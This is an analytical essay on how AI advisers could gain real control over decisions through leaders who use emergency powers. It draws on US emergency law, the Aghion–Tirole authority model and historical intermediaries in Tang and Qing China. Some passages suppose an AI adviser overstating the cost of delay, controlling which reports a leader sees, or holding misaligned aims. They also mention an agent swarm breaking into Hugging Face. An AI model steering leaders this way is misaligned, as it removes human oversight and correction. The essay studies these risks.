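# How AI systems could gain authority through leaders who hold emergency powers

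## Emergency powers and who receives them

Emergency powers are legal powers, wider than the ordinary ones, that a government may use during a declared or recognised emergency such as a war, an epidemic or a financial collapse. They usually go to the executive, the person or office that heads a government and carries out its laws, such as a president, prime minister or governor. During the emergency, the executive can often do by order what would normally require a vote of the legislature, and can restrict rights that courts would normally protect. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, and at least 125 national governments that did so on health grounds during the Covid-19 pandemic.

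Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now summarise intelligence, draft orders, recommend decisions and act on instructions, and people who study the risks of AI ask whether such systems could gain power over human affairs. Legislatures wrote emergency laws for human office-holders, and no known emergency law gives power to a machine, so any authority that an AI system gained in a crisis would have to pass through a person. The system would advise that person or carry out their orders. The person would keep the legal right to decide (formal authority), while effective control over the decision (real authority) would move to the system. Whether this can happen depends first on what powers leaders receive in an emergency and whether they give them back.

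### Where the powers come from

Some emergency powers come from a constitution. In 1795 France became the first modern nation state to put emergency provisions in its constitution, and about nine in ten constitutions now have them. Bjørnskov and Voigt compare these provisions by what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who checks that the government acts legally, who exercises the powers, and what the powers are. The grounds for declaring an emergency have broadened. In 1950 about 7 percent of constitutions with emergency provisions listed disasters as a ground; by 2017 more than a third did. The powers commonly include suspending freedom of movement and assembly, censoring the press, searching homes without a warrant, and using soldiers inside the country.

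A legislature can also pass a standing law that a leader activates in a crisis. The United States relies mainly on this method, since its Constitution says little about emergencies beyond a clause on suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president must give public notice of an emergency, the declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress has a way to overturn it. The powers themselves come from many other laws, which, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes, even include rules on dumping garbage at sea. According to Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026), nearly 100 provisions in these laws require only the declaration itself.

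One law on the list, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), sets a further condition. It applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. After declaring an emergency over such a threat, a president may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit imports, exports and dealings in foreign property. Presidents have long used the act to impose sanctions.

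The main powers of the Defense Production Act of 1950, by contrast, do not require a declared emergency. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could make private industry produce what the military needed. According to Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, it lets the president require companies to fill certain orders first, expand production with loans and subsidies, and gather information from firms. President Trump used the priority power during the pandemic to make General Motors and others build ventilators. President Biden used the information power in his executive order on AI, which required developers to report on how they trained and tested their models. Mehra argues that this went beyond the statute, since Congress meant it for tangible goods in tangible crises and the risks of AI were mostly speculative. A declared emergency widens the president's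 powers under the Act. Diamond describes how Trump's "National Energy Emergency", declared on his first day back in office in January 2025, made available a waiver of the limits on directing investment into domestic industry.

Finally, some leaders claim emergency powers that no text grants. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of the main national traditions, contrasts legalists, who want constitutions to hold emergency powers within set limits, with extralegalists, who think a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law. President Truman came close to the extralegalist position in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War though no statute authorised it. The Supreme Court stopped him, and Justice Robert Jackson warned in that case that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies", a line that Chief Justice John Roberts returned to in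 2026.

### Why the executive holds them

The usual reason for giving emergency powers to a single leader is speed. A legislature has to assemble, debate and vote, while a president can sign an order in minutes. Secrets are also easier to keep in a small office than in a chamber of several hundred, and a single office-holder gives voters and courts one person to blame. Alexander Hamilton made all of these points in 1788 in *Federalist* No. 70, where he credited a single executive with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" and warned that an executive made up of several people conceals faults and destroys responsibility.

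*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes two ways to grant emergency powers. In the neo-Roman model, the constitution itself provides for exceptional powers, as the Roman Republic did when it appointed a dictator for at most six months. In the legislative model, parliament delegates powers to the executive by statute, then monitors their use, investigates abuses, and extends or withdraws them. An executive officer exercises the powers under either model, and the models differ mostly in who monitors that officer. The National Emergencies Act belongs to the legislative model but departs from it in one large way, because Congress made the delegation once, in 1976, and presidents have activated it ever since without needing further approval from Congress.

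Constitutions increasingly let the head of state declare an emergency. Of the countries with emergency clauses that Bjørnskov and Voigt examined, 22 of 37 (59 percent) did so in 1950 and 129 of 159 (81 percent) did so by 2017. About one in ten gave the decision to the whole cabinet, and about as many to the legislature. But 56 percent of emergency constitutions now require someone else to approve the declaration, up from 44 percent. Bjørnskov and Voigt used such features to build an index that runs from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for none. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, which is surprising, but the index covers only constitutional text, not statutes or conduct. Their method puts the United States in a group they label "Serious on rights", which would be hard to guess from the statutes just described.

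A constitution can give emergency powers to the head of the military or to technocrats. The French state of siege, for example, gives wide powers to the army. Emergency law therefore already allows power to pass from elected leaders to specialists, and an AI system that took over some of the specialists' work could gain power in the same way. Unlike an AI system, however, a general or a technocrat is a person whom a court can summon and a later government can prosecute.

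A leader who holds emergency powers must rule quickly on matters that several ministries and a parliament would otherwise have worked through, and nobody is expert in all of them. Whoever briefs the leader therefore has more influence than in ordinary times. Outside scrutiny also weakens. *Unlawful Actions for Good*, by Schmidt and Kimbrell, quotes a passage that lists three effects of wars and terrorist attacks: the public rallies round the leader, opponents fall silent for fear of seeming disloyal, and judges and legislators defer.

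Schmidt and Kimbrell, who work for a foundation that campaigns to limit emergency powers, were answering two law professors, Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos. Chachko and Linos grant that governments often abuse these powers but think that sometimes only an emergency can break a political deadlock. They cite the European Union, which used emergency powers to effectively double its budget. They would accept lasting reforms made with emergency powers if there were broad consensus for them. Schmidt and Kimbrell reply that a crisis itself produces consensus, so agreement reached during one is poor evidence that people will still agree afterwards. This seems right as far as it goes, and it applies equally to agreement about which tools a government should use in a crisis.

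### How emergencies end, and how often they do not

Rome used the simplest limit on emergency power, a fixed term for the dictator. Modern constitutions have been slow to adopt it. In 1979 a little under 19 percent of constitutions limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature to approve any extension, and by 2017 the share was 36 percent. Some governments also declare emergencies unlawfully. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 declarations and judged 115 unlawful. Autocratic governments were the more frequent offenders.

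Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act because American emergencies did not end. According to Little's history, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four old ones still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. The Act ended those four and required emergencies to be renewed yearly. Its strongest check allowed both houses of Congress to end an emergency by a vote that needed no presidential signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that legislative vetoes of this kind were unconstitutional. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, a majority Diamond calls effectively insurmountable.

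Presidents now routinely renew national emergencies. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 in effect in February 2021, and The Preamble more recently counted 48. Presidents had made 89 declarations under the National Emergencies Act by September 2025, according to UCF Global Perspectives' *Understanding Emergency Declarations* (2025), so roughly half of the emergencies declared under it are still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979, and Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* records its latest renewal in November 2025. The same list includes a further emergency over Iran, which President Carter declared in April 1980. His order of January 1981 lifted the prohibitions but left the emergency in effect, and no president appears to have renewed or ended it since, which is a reason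 to treat any exact total with some care.

Emergency declarations have become more frequent. Presidents made about seven per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review (2025). Trump had already made eight in his second term when WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* appeared. Diamond counts emergency orders that do not rest on IEEPA, and finds that Trump issued about as many in one year as any predecessor this century did in a whole presidency. His data come from the legal centre where he works, which opposes the administration's energy orders in particular, and they include any order that contains the word "emergency". That method is crude, but it does not explain a gap this large.

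Courts can limit a president's use of emergency powers, but this takes time, as a February 2026 ruling showed. Trump had declared emergencies over illicit drugs and the trade deficit, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from almost every country. No president had previously read the statute as allowing tariffs. On 20 February the Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that it does not. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) explains the reasoning. The government relied on the words "regulate . . . importation". The majority answered that to regulate does not ordinarily mean to tax, that none of the eight other verbs in the same clause lets a president raise revenue, and that Congress names tariffs expressly when it delegates power over them.

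The six agreed on the result but not on the reasoning. Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear authorisation from Congress for steps of extraordinary economic or political significance. Justice Kagan, with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, arguing that tariffs are a plain and historically familiar way to regulate imports.

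The case shows two limits on the protection such rulings offer. The first drug-related tariffs dated from February 2025 and stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided about a year later, because the lower courts had paused their own rulings. The Court also ruled only on what the power covers, not on the emergencies themselves. Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* records that Trump dropped the Cuba-related tariffs but kept that emergency. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* (2026) adds that the ruling left open whether a president may use IEEPA for embargoes or quotas, and that presidents lose little by trying, since a declaration takes effect at once and courts move slowly.

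Reform has gone further in the states than in Congress. After Covid-19 began, the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution in 2021 so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and legislatures in Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. In Congress, the ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended any national emergency that Congress did not approve within 30 days. Committees in both houses approved it in December 2024 with a single vote against, but by May 2026 nobody had reintroduced it in the new Congress.

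### Defining an AI emergency in advance

A 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that those state reforms were reactive and partisan because they came after governors had already used the powers. It proposes writing the rules for an AI emergency before one happens. Legislators wrote many state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often included any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, so an AI incident could easily qualify. The governor could then suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The commentary reports that employees of leading AI companies, at a recent conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, speculated about swarms of AI agents (programs that act over many steps without a person directing each one) taking hospital systems offline. In a similar incident in July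 2026, such a swarm broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentary also cites a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity. The worry is that officials will act on such fears.

Under the proposal, a governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, for instance if a technical body independent of the company involved confirmed that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would list the powers that apply and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property and suspending unrelated laws.

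An obvious objection is that these rules could slow the response to an emergency, but according to the commentary, nothing in them stops a governor from responding in the first hours. That answers the objection for the ratification window but less well for the trigger, because the commentary considers a company's own warning insufficient and an independent finding can take weeks. OpenAI's agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack of 11 to 13 July, and the company had worked out its own part by 20 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its independent investigation only on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. A faster preliminary finding might be possible, but a state would need to have the investigators and their access to company records in place beforehand.

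The ban on commandeering property also looks doubtful, because if a dangerous system is running on privately owned servers, control of those servers may be the one thing the governor needs. No state can limit the president's emergency powers, because state law does not bind the president. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and a president could declare one over AI tomorrow. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would fit an accident at an American company badly, since it requires a substantially foreign threat, but the president could still use the provisions that depend only on the declaration.

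The proposal does not mention that a technical body whose finding unlocks emergency powers has a great deal of influence over whether the governor gets them. Given the volume of records, its staff would probably use AI tools to reconstruct what thousands of agents had done. If they did, the judgment of an AI system would enter the process before the governor had any emergency powers to delegate.

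### The argument to be tested

The case that AI systems could gain authority through leaders with emergency powers comes down to four claims.

1. In an emergency, leaders gain power, because the law widens what they may do and the other branches check them less.
2. Leaders with more to decide and less time rely on AI systems, both for advice and to carry out their orders.
3. That reliance shifts real control over decisions away from the leader, while formal authority stays put.
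4. The shift outlasts the crisis.

The argument could hold even if the AI system had no aims, and would be more worrying if it had some.

The claim that leaders gain power is the best supported of the four, at least for the United States, although courts sometimes take some of that power back, as they did in the tariff ruling. The claim about duration has a little support from the same history, but less than it may seem. A legal power persists because a president signs a renewal once a year and few people object. A habit of relying on a machine would persist for other reasons, and a president could cancel a software contract while keeping the Iran emergency going for another decade.

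The whole sequence occurs only if all four claims hold. If each held in three crises out of four, independently of the others, the sequence would occur in about one crisis in three (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The claims are probably not independent, because a leader who has gained more power has more decisions to make and so more reason to hand some over.

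## Holding authority on paper and exercising it in fact

If relying on a machine can shift control away from a leader, control must be separable from the legal right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of how formal and real authority diverge inside organisations. Shareholders, for instance, elect a company's directors but often have little control over the board. The board may defer to the chief executive, who often approves whatever the divisions send up. Aghion and Tirole add that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

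The German sociologist Max Weber, whose main work on bureaucracy appeared in the early 1920s, described this idea before economists did. He compared a political ruler who faces trained officials to a dilettante who faces experts. The ruler can dismiss any of the officials, but they know the files and the procedures. Aghion and Tirole take from Weber the observation that officials can have substantial control over how a bureaucracy runs without owning any of the offices or equipment they use. Like him, they attribute this control to information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

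*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) uses a different distinction, taken from Weber, between the legal right to give a command and the probability that people will obey it. This distinction matters for operators, who carry out a leader's decisions and may fail to do so. Aghion and Tirole's model, which is about advisers, explains how a leader whose staff obey every order can still have little say over what the orders contain.

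### The model, step by step

The model has a leader and an adviser (a "principal" and an "agent" in the paper), who can carry out one of several projects or none. At first, all the projects look alike to both. A decision then goes through four steps.

1. Both investigate. With probability E the leader learns exactly how every project would turn out, and otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser learns the same with probability e. Raising either probability takes costly effort.
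2. An adviser who has learned the facts recommends the project that suits the adviser best. An adviser who has learned nothing recommends doing nothing.
3. A leader who has learned the facts picks her own favourite, whatever the adviser recommended.
4. A leader who has learned nothing accepts the recommendation. On average it will do her some good, whereas a project picked blindly could be disastrous.

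The adviser therefore decides, in effect, whenever the adviser has found out and the leader has not, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. How much this matters to the leader depends on the probability that the adviser's favourite project is also hers, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence and write as α.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured E or e for a real government. Suppose α is 0.8 throughout. In ordinary times, the leader learns the facts 60 percent of the time (E = 0.6) and the adviser 50 percent (e = 0.5). In a crisis, the leader has less time and more to decide, so E falls to 0.1, while e rises to 0.9 for an adviser who works on nothing else.

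| | Ordinary times (E = 0.6, e = 0.5) | Crisis (E = 0.1, e = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader decides on her own knowledge | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Adviser in effect decides | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Adviser in effect decides, against the leader's interest | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The adviser's share of decisions quadruples, and so does the share that go against the leader's interest. But the leader gets her favourite project 76 percent of the time in ordinary times (0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20) and 75 percent of the time in the crisis, with far less effort. If she judged by results alone, she would hardly notice that she had lost control. When she doesn't get her favourite project, the usual reason in ordinary times is that nothing happens, while in the crisis it is that the government does something she would not have chosen. With emergency powers, this could be a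 detention order or a closed border.

In the model, E and e move in these directions because of what the leader and the adviser each gain from investigating. The leader investigates until the burden of a little more effort equals the gain. Her gain is (1 − αe)B, where B is the value to her of her favourite project, so it shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or closer to her in interests. In the example it falls from 0.6B to 0.28B. The adviser's gain is (1 − E)b, where b is the adviser's private benefit from the project the adviser prefers, and it grows as the leader checks less. The leader therefore checks less when she has a well-informed adviser who shares her interests, and the adviser then becomes better informed.

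An emergency lowers E further. In one extension of the model, the leader supervises several subordinates, and each additional one makes it harder to check the others. Emergency powers have the same effect because they give the leader more matters to decide. In another extension, the leader must choose when to stop checking and act on a proposal that becomes worthless after a fixed time. The less time she has, the less thoroughly she checks, and if she trusts the adviser enough, she does not check at all. Aghion and Tirole also consider an adviser who submits late on purpose to give the leader less time to object, though they leave the formal analysis for later work. They expect this mainly from advisers whose favourite project differs from the leader's, which gives a leader good reason to read late proposals closely.

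### Where the assumptions matter

One assumption behind the formula (1 − E) × e is that the leader knows when she lacks the facts. E is the chance that she learns them for herself, but much of what a president knows comes from briefings. If the system that recommends a course of action also writes the briefing, the president may believe she is using her own knowledge to confirm or overrule its advice, when that knowledge came from the system. The formula would then understate the system's real authority, perhaps by a lot.

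Aghion and Tirole also assume that the adviser's favourite project never leaves the leader worse off than doing nothing. They note that if one of the projects would harm her, she regains some control even without knowing which one it is, because she can refuse to sign until the adviser gives her verifiable evidence that the recommended project is not the harmful one.

That remedy fails if the adviser cannot prove anything in the time available. Suppose the adviser's interests match the leader's with probability α, and that following the recommendation brings her a gain of B if they match and a loss of L if they don't. Picking a project blindly would be worse still. If doing nothing brings no loss, she should accept the recommendation only if αB − (1 − α)L is greater than zero. With B = 1 and L = 10, α must be above 91 percent. Now suppose that doing nothing brings a loss of C, because the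 epidemic spreads or the enemy advances while she waits. She should then accept whenever α is above (L − C)/(L + B). If C is 5, an α of 46 percent is enough, so she should take advice from an adviser whose interests match hers less than half the time. If C is as large as L, she should accept any recommendation.

This extension of the model makes the estimate of C very important, and in many emergencies the adviser supplies that estimate too. A system that overstated the cost of delay could get the leader to accept recommendations they would otherwise refuse, even if it described the options accurately. Also, when inaction is costly, an uninformed adviser can no longer safely recommend doing nothing. It may guess instead, and an uninformed leader can't tell a guess from a finding.

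The model was built for human subordinates, who have to be motivated. An AI system does not need a private benefit to read ten thousand reports overnight, so its e depends on its abilities and on the data it receives. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine a principal who can give decision authority either to an AI, whose choices match her interests better, or to a human agent, who has to put in effort to learn what the options are worth. A human who expects a machine to decide has less reason to make that effort. The paper shows that a principal who wants the effort is more likely to leave the human in charge, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

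This gives leaders a reason unrelated to safety to keep human officials in charge. The reason presumably weakens as the machine's information improves and the officials' effort matters less. Athey and her colleagues also treat authority as something a principal hands over deliberately, whereas a leader with emergency powers may hand over nothing on paper. Gans's slides in Technology Policy Institute's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) come closer to that case under the heading "Inattention and Real Machine Authority". He supposes that human judgment gets worse as it has to cover more situations, so that machine authority replaces human oversight beyond some point. The slides only sketch the argument, but it resembles Aghion and Tirole's account of an overloaded superior.

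### A test of real authority

A leader who signs what an AI system recommends may have reached the same view on her own, so the number of recommendations she signs does not show how much the system influences her. A better measure is how often her decision would change if the recommendation changed.

In the illustrative numbers, the leader does what the adviser recommends in 88 percent of cases in ordinary times and 98 percent in the crisis, either because she knows no better or because she independently wants the same thing. Someone who saw only which recommendations she signed would notice a modest change. But the share of decisions that a different recommendation would have changed rises from 40 percent to 90 percent.

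Researchers who study AI advice use both kinds of measure. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made 50 predictions with advice from several AI systems. The experimenters recorded how often final answers matched the AI's and how often people ended up correct when they had initially disagreed with it. The second measure is better evidence of influence because it starts from what the person thought before seeing the advice. Asking people whether the advice influenced them works less well. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) treats changes in people's decisions and their awareness of the AI's influence as separate outcomes, because what people think of an AI adviser does not always match how much they rely on it. A president's assurance that he makes his own decisions is therefore weak evidence, even if he is sincere.

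The test only makes sense for a named decision. A thermostat scores close to the maximum for deciding when the boiler runs, because the boiler would do something else if the thermostat signalled something else. But the householder chooses the temperature, and the thermostat has no influence over that choice. Similarly, an AI system that schedules aid convoys could control every route while ministers still chose which towns received aid.

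A map also scores highly, since a traveller who relies on one would take a different road if the map showed a different road. Yet it sounds odd to say that a map has authority, mainly because whoever drew it made the choices in it. The test measures how much the traveller depends on the map, not who controls what it shows. The question of control also arises for an AI system, and *The Authority Resolution Framework* assigns control to the people who design and configure the system. On this view, an AI agent has no interest of its own in being obeyed. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would have such an interest.

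An adviser's influence depends on how far the recommendation changes. A patient who trusts a doctor would take a different pill if the doctor prescribed it, but would refuse an amputation for a cough. Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which Aghion and Tirole quote, includes this limit, since a worker accepts a boss's choices only within an "area of acceptance". The test should therefore change the recommendation by degrees to find the point at which the leader stops following it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reviews research showing that people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their first judgment, but that clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first. The clinicians may have been right to do so, but their response shows that expertise does not always keep the area of acceptance small.

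The hardest case is a system whose advice a leader always follows because it is always right. Suppose one leader works through every recommendation and agrees with it, while another signs without reading. Their records are identical, but the first would reject a wrong recommendation and the second would sign it, so the system has real authority only over the second leader's decisions. The model predicts that the first leader will also start signing without reading. When α and e both equal 1, the gain from checking, (1 − αe)B, is zero, so a leader who responds to incentives stops checking. This does no harm as long as the system stays right, but the system might change, or meet a kind of crisis it handles badly, after the leader has lost the habit of checking.

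Governments could run the test by including altered recommendations in crisis exercises, since nobody can give a president false advice during a real war. Leaders could also write down a provisional view before they see the system's advice, as participants do in many experiments. A software update might serve as a natural experiment if the new version gives different advice on similar cases and decisions change accordingly.

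None of these tests would catch influence over which options reach the leader. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's work to AI decision support and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off. A complete test would vary the options as well as the recommendation. Aghion and Tirole also warn that counting how often a superior overrules her subordinates can mislead, because subordinates do not make proposals they expect her to refuse.

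### What the law can require

American law distinguishes a decision from the paperwork around it. In June 1866 the Secretary of the Navy dismissed a marine lieutenant, Thomas McElrath, for desertion. McElrath later sued for back pay, arguing that only the president could dismiss him and that the order had not come from the president. In the Supreme Court's 1880 decision, *McElrath v. United States*, Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that the Constitution and laws require the president to perform some acts personally. He added that no president could personally supervise everything the executive branch does, that it may be very difficult to say which acts he must perform himself, and that the Court would not attempt a general rule.

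The Court did not need one, because the president had nominated a replacement and the Senate had confirmed him, which removed McElrath anyway. The passage that lawyers now cite is therefore an aside, and the case gives little guidance on where the line falls. The power in dispute was a wartime one. An 1862 law let the president dismiss any officer he judged unsuitable, and the Court held that the "time of peace" that would end this power began only with a proclamation in August 1866, more than a year after the main Confederate armies surrendered.

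In practice presidents act mostly through others. Courts presume that a department head's official acts are the president's own, a rule that Chan Robles' *The President as Law Enforcer*, an annotation of the Constitution, supports with a case from 1839. *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, concludes that a president who has decided to approve a bill may tell an aide to add his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. The opinion relies on seventeenth-century English cases, including one from 1632 that treated a single seal as binding on all the officers of a royal forest who had agreed to it. President Obama planned to use this procedure for a bill that reached him while he was abroad, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign”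 Mean?*. But the opinion stresses that it does not suggest a president may delegate the decision to approve a bill.

This rule works fairly well for signatures, because an investigator can usually establish whether the president gave the instruction by finding out who received it and when, and there is often a document. It works much less well for reliance. Legally, a president who glances at a recommendation and says yes has made the decision just as much as one who spent a week on it. Presidents have always taken advice, no rule sets how much of the thinking must be their own, and American courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision. In the model's terms, the law requires the leader to make the choice but sets no minimum for E.

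In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to have their own AI adviser. He asks whether Article II of the Constitution, which vests executive power in the president, imposes a duty to maintain independent judgment, but leaves the question open. Even if such a duty exists, a breach would be hard to prove, although it might be easier with an AI adviser than with a human one, because prompts and outputs leave a record that a conversation in a corridor does not. DiNapoli thinks some of these records may fall under the Presidential Records Act, which requires a president's documents to be preserved. He also notes that a president's deliberations with an AI system raise questions of executive privilege, so courts and Congress might not see the records when they needed them.

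Legislators could instead regulate the conditions under which a leader approves a recommendation. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which is about laboratories, approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds competence, time and a practical ability to stop the action. These conditions are sensible, but time is the first to run short in a crisis. Requiring the system to explain itself would probably not make up for the lost time, since *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together.

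### Authority that the governed cannot assess

A leader may have good reasons to follow an adviser who knows more than she does. Several works from 2026 examine whether the people who live under the resulting orders also have reason to accept them. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have a roughly equal understanding. The political philosopher John Rawls, for example, held that political power is legitimate only if its exercise can be justified by reasons accessible to all citizens, who must be able to follow those reasons in order to weigh them.

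Rost separates two ways this can happen. A system's reasoning may be hidden because people lack the tools to inspect it or because a company keeps it secret, and better tools or laws could solve that. Or people may have full access to the reasoning and still be unable to follow it, which he regards as the deeper problem. The secrecy problem arose in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing even though its workings were a trade secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and ruled that it could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this line between advising and deciding holds while judges can still exercise independent judgment, which in the model means while E is well above zero.

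The most promising defence of authority that people do not understand comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They do not need to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record, as people judge a central bank by inflation. Rost accepts that this could work when an AI system is moderately more capable than the people it advises. When the gap is very large, he argues, people cannot tell what would have happened without the system's advice, and the system may be able to shape the measures by which they judge it. He also cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

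Rost expects that a very large gap would also make the three usual safeguards fail together. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still summon its governor to testify and can replace the governor at the end of a term. But overseers who cannot evaluate an AI system's performance at all cannot judge its explanations, its answers to their questions or whether it deserves to be replaced.

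Rost makes this argument about a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human institution, with a binding role in government. An AI system that advises a leader during an emergency would have no such role, and voters could still remove the leader and courts could still review her orders. This makes the emergency case less severe than Rost's. The difference matters less if the leader does not understand the advice either, because her public explanation of an order may then have little to do with why the system recommended it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) considers what the public will recognise as rightful. It describes government by algorithm as "governance by no one" and argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct.

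Raz's defence looks especially weak in an emergency, because a record takes time to build and crises are rare. Even if a system had given good advice in ten serious crises out of ten, which is more than most leaders will face, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four at the usual 95 percent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). A long record on routine matters would give a more precise estimate, but it might not carry over to an invasion or a new disease. If the record is such weak evidence, the leader has to examine the advice itself. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) lists what someone must be able to ask: what the system optimised, what evidence it left out, how it could still fail, and whether it answered the question it received.

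## Advisers and go-betweens who gained power in past emergencies

In each of the cases below, a ruler under pressure opened a faster channel for reports and orders. Whoever ran the channel became an intermediary, someone who controls what information reaches a leader and in what form the leader's orders go out. Historians remember these channels because the people who ran them became powerful. Rulers have presumably opened many others that closed with the crisis and left little trace, so the cases show how authority can shift to an intermediary but not how often it does.

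### Tang China after the An Lushan rebellion

In 755 the frontier general An Lushan rebelled against the Tang dynasty, which then ruled China. The dynasty did not defeat the rebels until 763, and later that year a Tibetan army occupied the capital. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026), which compares the intermediaries of imperial China with AI systems, uses this period as one of its main cases. The regular ministries were thorough but slow, so emperors who wanted to get orders to regional commanders quickly used the eunuchs who served in the inner palace. In 765 Emperor Daizong created the post of shumishi, or commissioner for privy affairs, for a eunuch who would coordinate his paperwork.

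The commissioners began as messengers but came to decide which reports the emperor saw first and which could wait. An emperor with more reports than he could read treated the ones on top as urgent. Niu calls this "routing capture" and points out that a eunuch did not need to falsify anything. In a hypothetical case, he could keep a famine from affecting the emperor's decision on a military campaign by holding back the report until the campaign was approved. The historical evidence is a passage in the *New History of the Tang*, according to which the commissioners' power eventually exceeded the chancellor's. The compilers finished the history in 1060, about 150 years after the dynasty fell. They were hardly neutral, because they were scholar-officials, the class that had lost most to the eunuchs.

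The order of events suggests that control of documents only partly explains the eunuchs' power. The office gained most of its importance from the 870s, more than a century after Daizong created it. By then the eunuchs had acquired an army, which Niu does not discuss. Daizong had a powerful eunuch general, Yu Chao'en, killed in 770 and claimed he had committed suicide. But in 783 mutinous troops drove the next emperor, Dezong, from the capital. His guards failed him, his eunuchs stayed with him, and he gave the eunuchs command of the Divine Strategy Army, the strongest force near the capital. This second emergency undid what Daizong had achieved. In the late Tang the two commissioners and the two eunuch commanders of that army could influence who became chancellor and even who became emperor.

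Emperors tried to take this power back. In 835 Emperor Wenzong and some of his ministers planned to massacre the leading eunuchs, who discovered the plot and killed the ministers. The eunuchs lost power only in 903, when a warlord had most of them killed. He ended the dynasty four years later. Later dynasties kept the office but gave it to men who were not eunuchs, and under the Song dynasty it ran the country's military affairs.

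### The Qing Grand Council

The Qing dynasty fought the Dzungars, a Mongol people of Inner Asia, on and off from 1687 to 1758. Around 1729 the Yongzheng emperor, preparing a campaign against them, gathered small groups of trusted men inside the palace to handle army finances and strategy in secret. These groups developed into the Grand Council, whose full Chinese name means "Office for Handling Confidential Military Affairs". In *Monarchs and Ministers* (1991), the historian Beatrice Bartlett shows that the council was more than a wartime office that continued after the war. Yongzheng's son, the Qianlong emperor, combined several of his father's improvised bodies into a regular institution.

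The councillors held other posts in the government, and the council itself remained an informal body. But over the eighteenth century it came to supervise the flow of documents and most of the business of central government. Bartlett argues that this tended to reduce the emperor's independence. She adds that the Qianlong emperor could always have rejected his ministers' recommendations on high policy, though he approved nearly all of them, occasionally amended one and rarely rejected one. She defended this qualification in *Communications to the Editor*, an exchange of letters in *The Journal of Asian Studies* with another historian, Norman Kutcher, who she thought had left it out.

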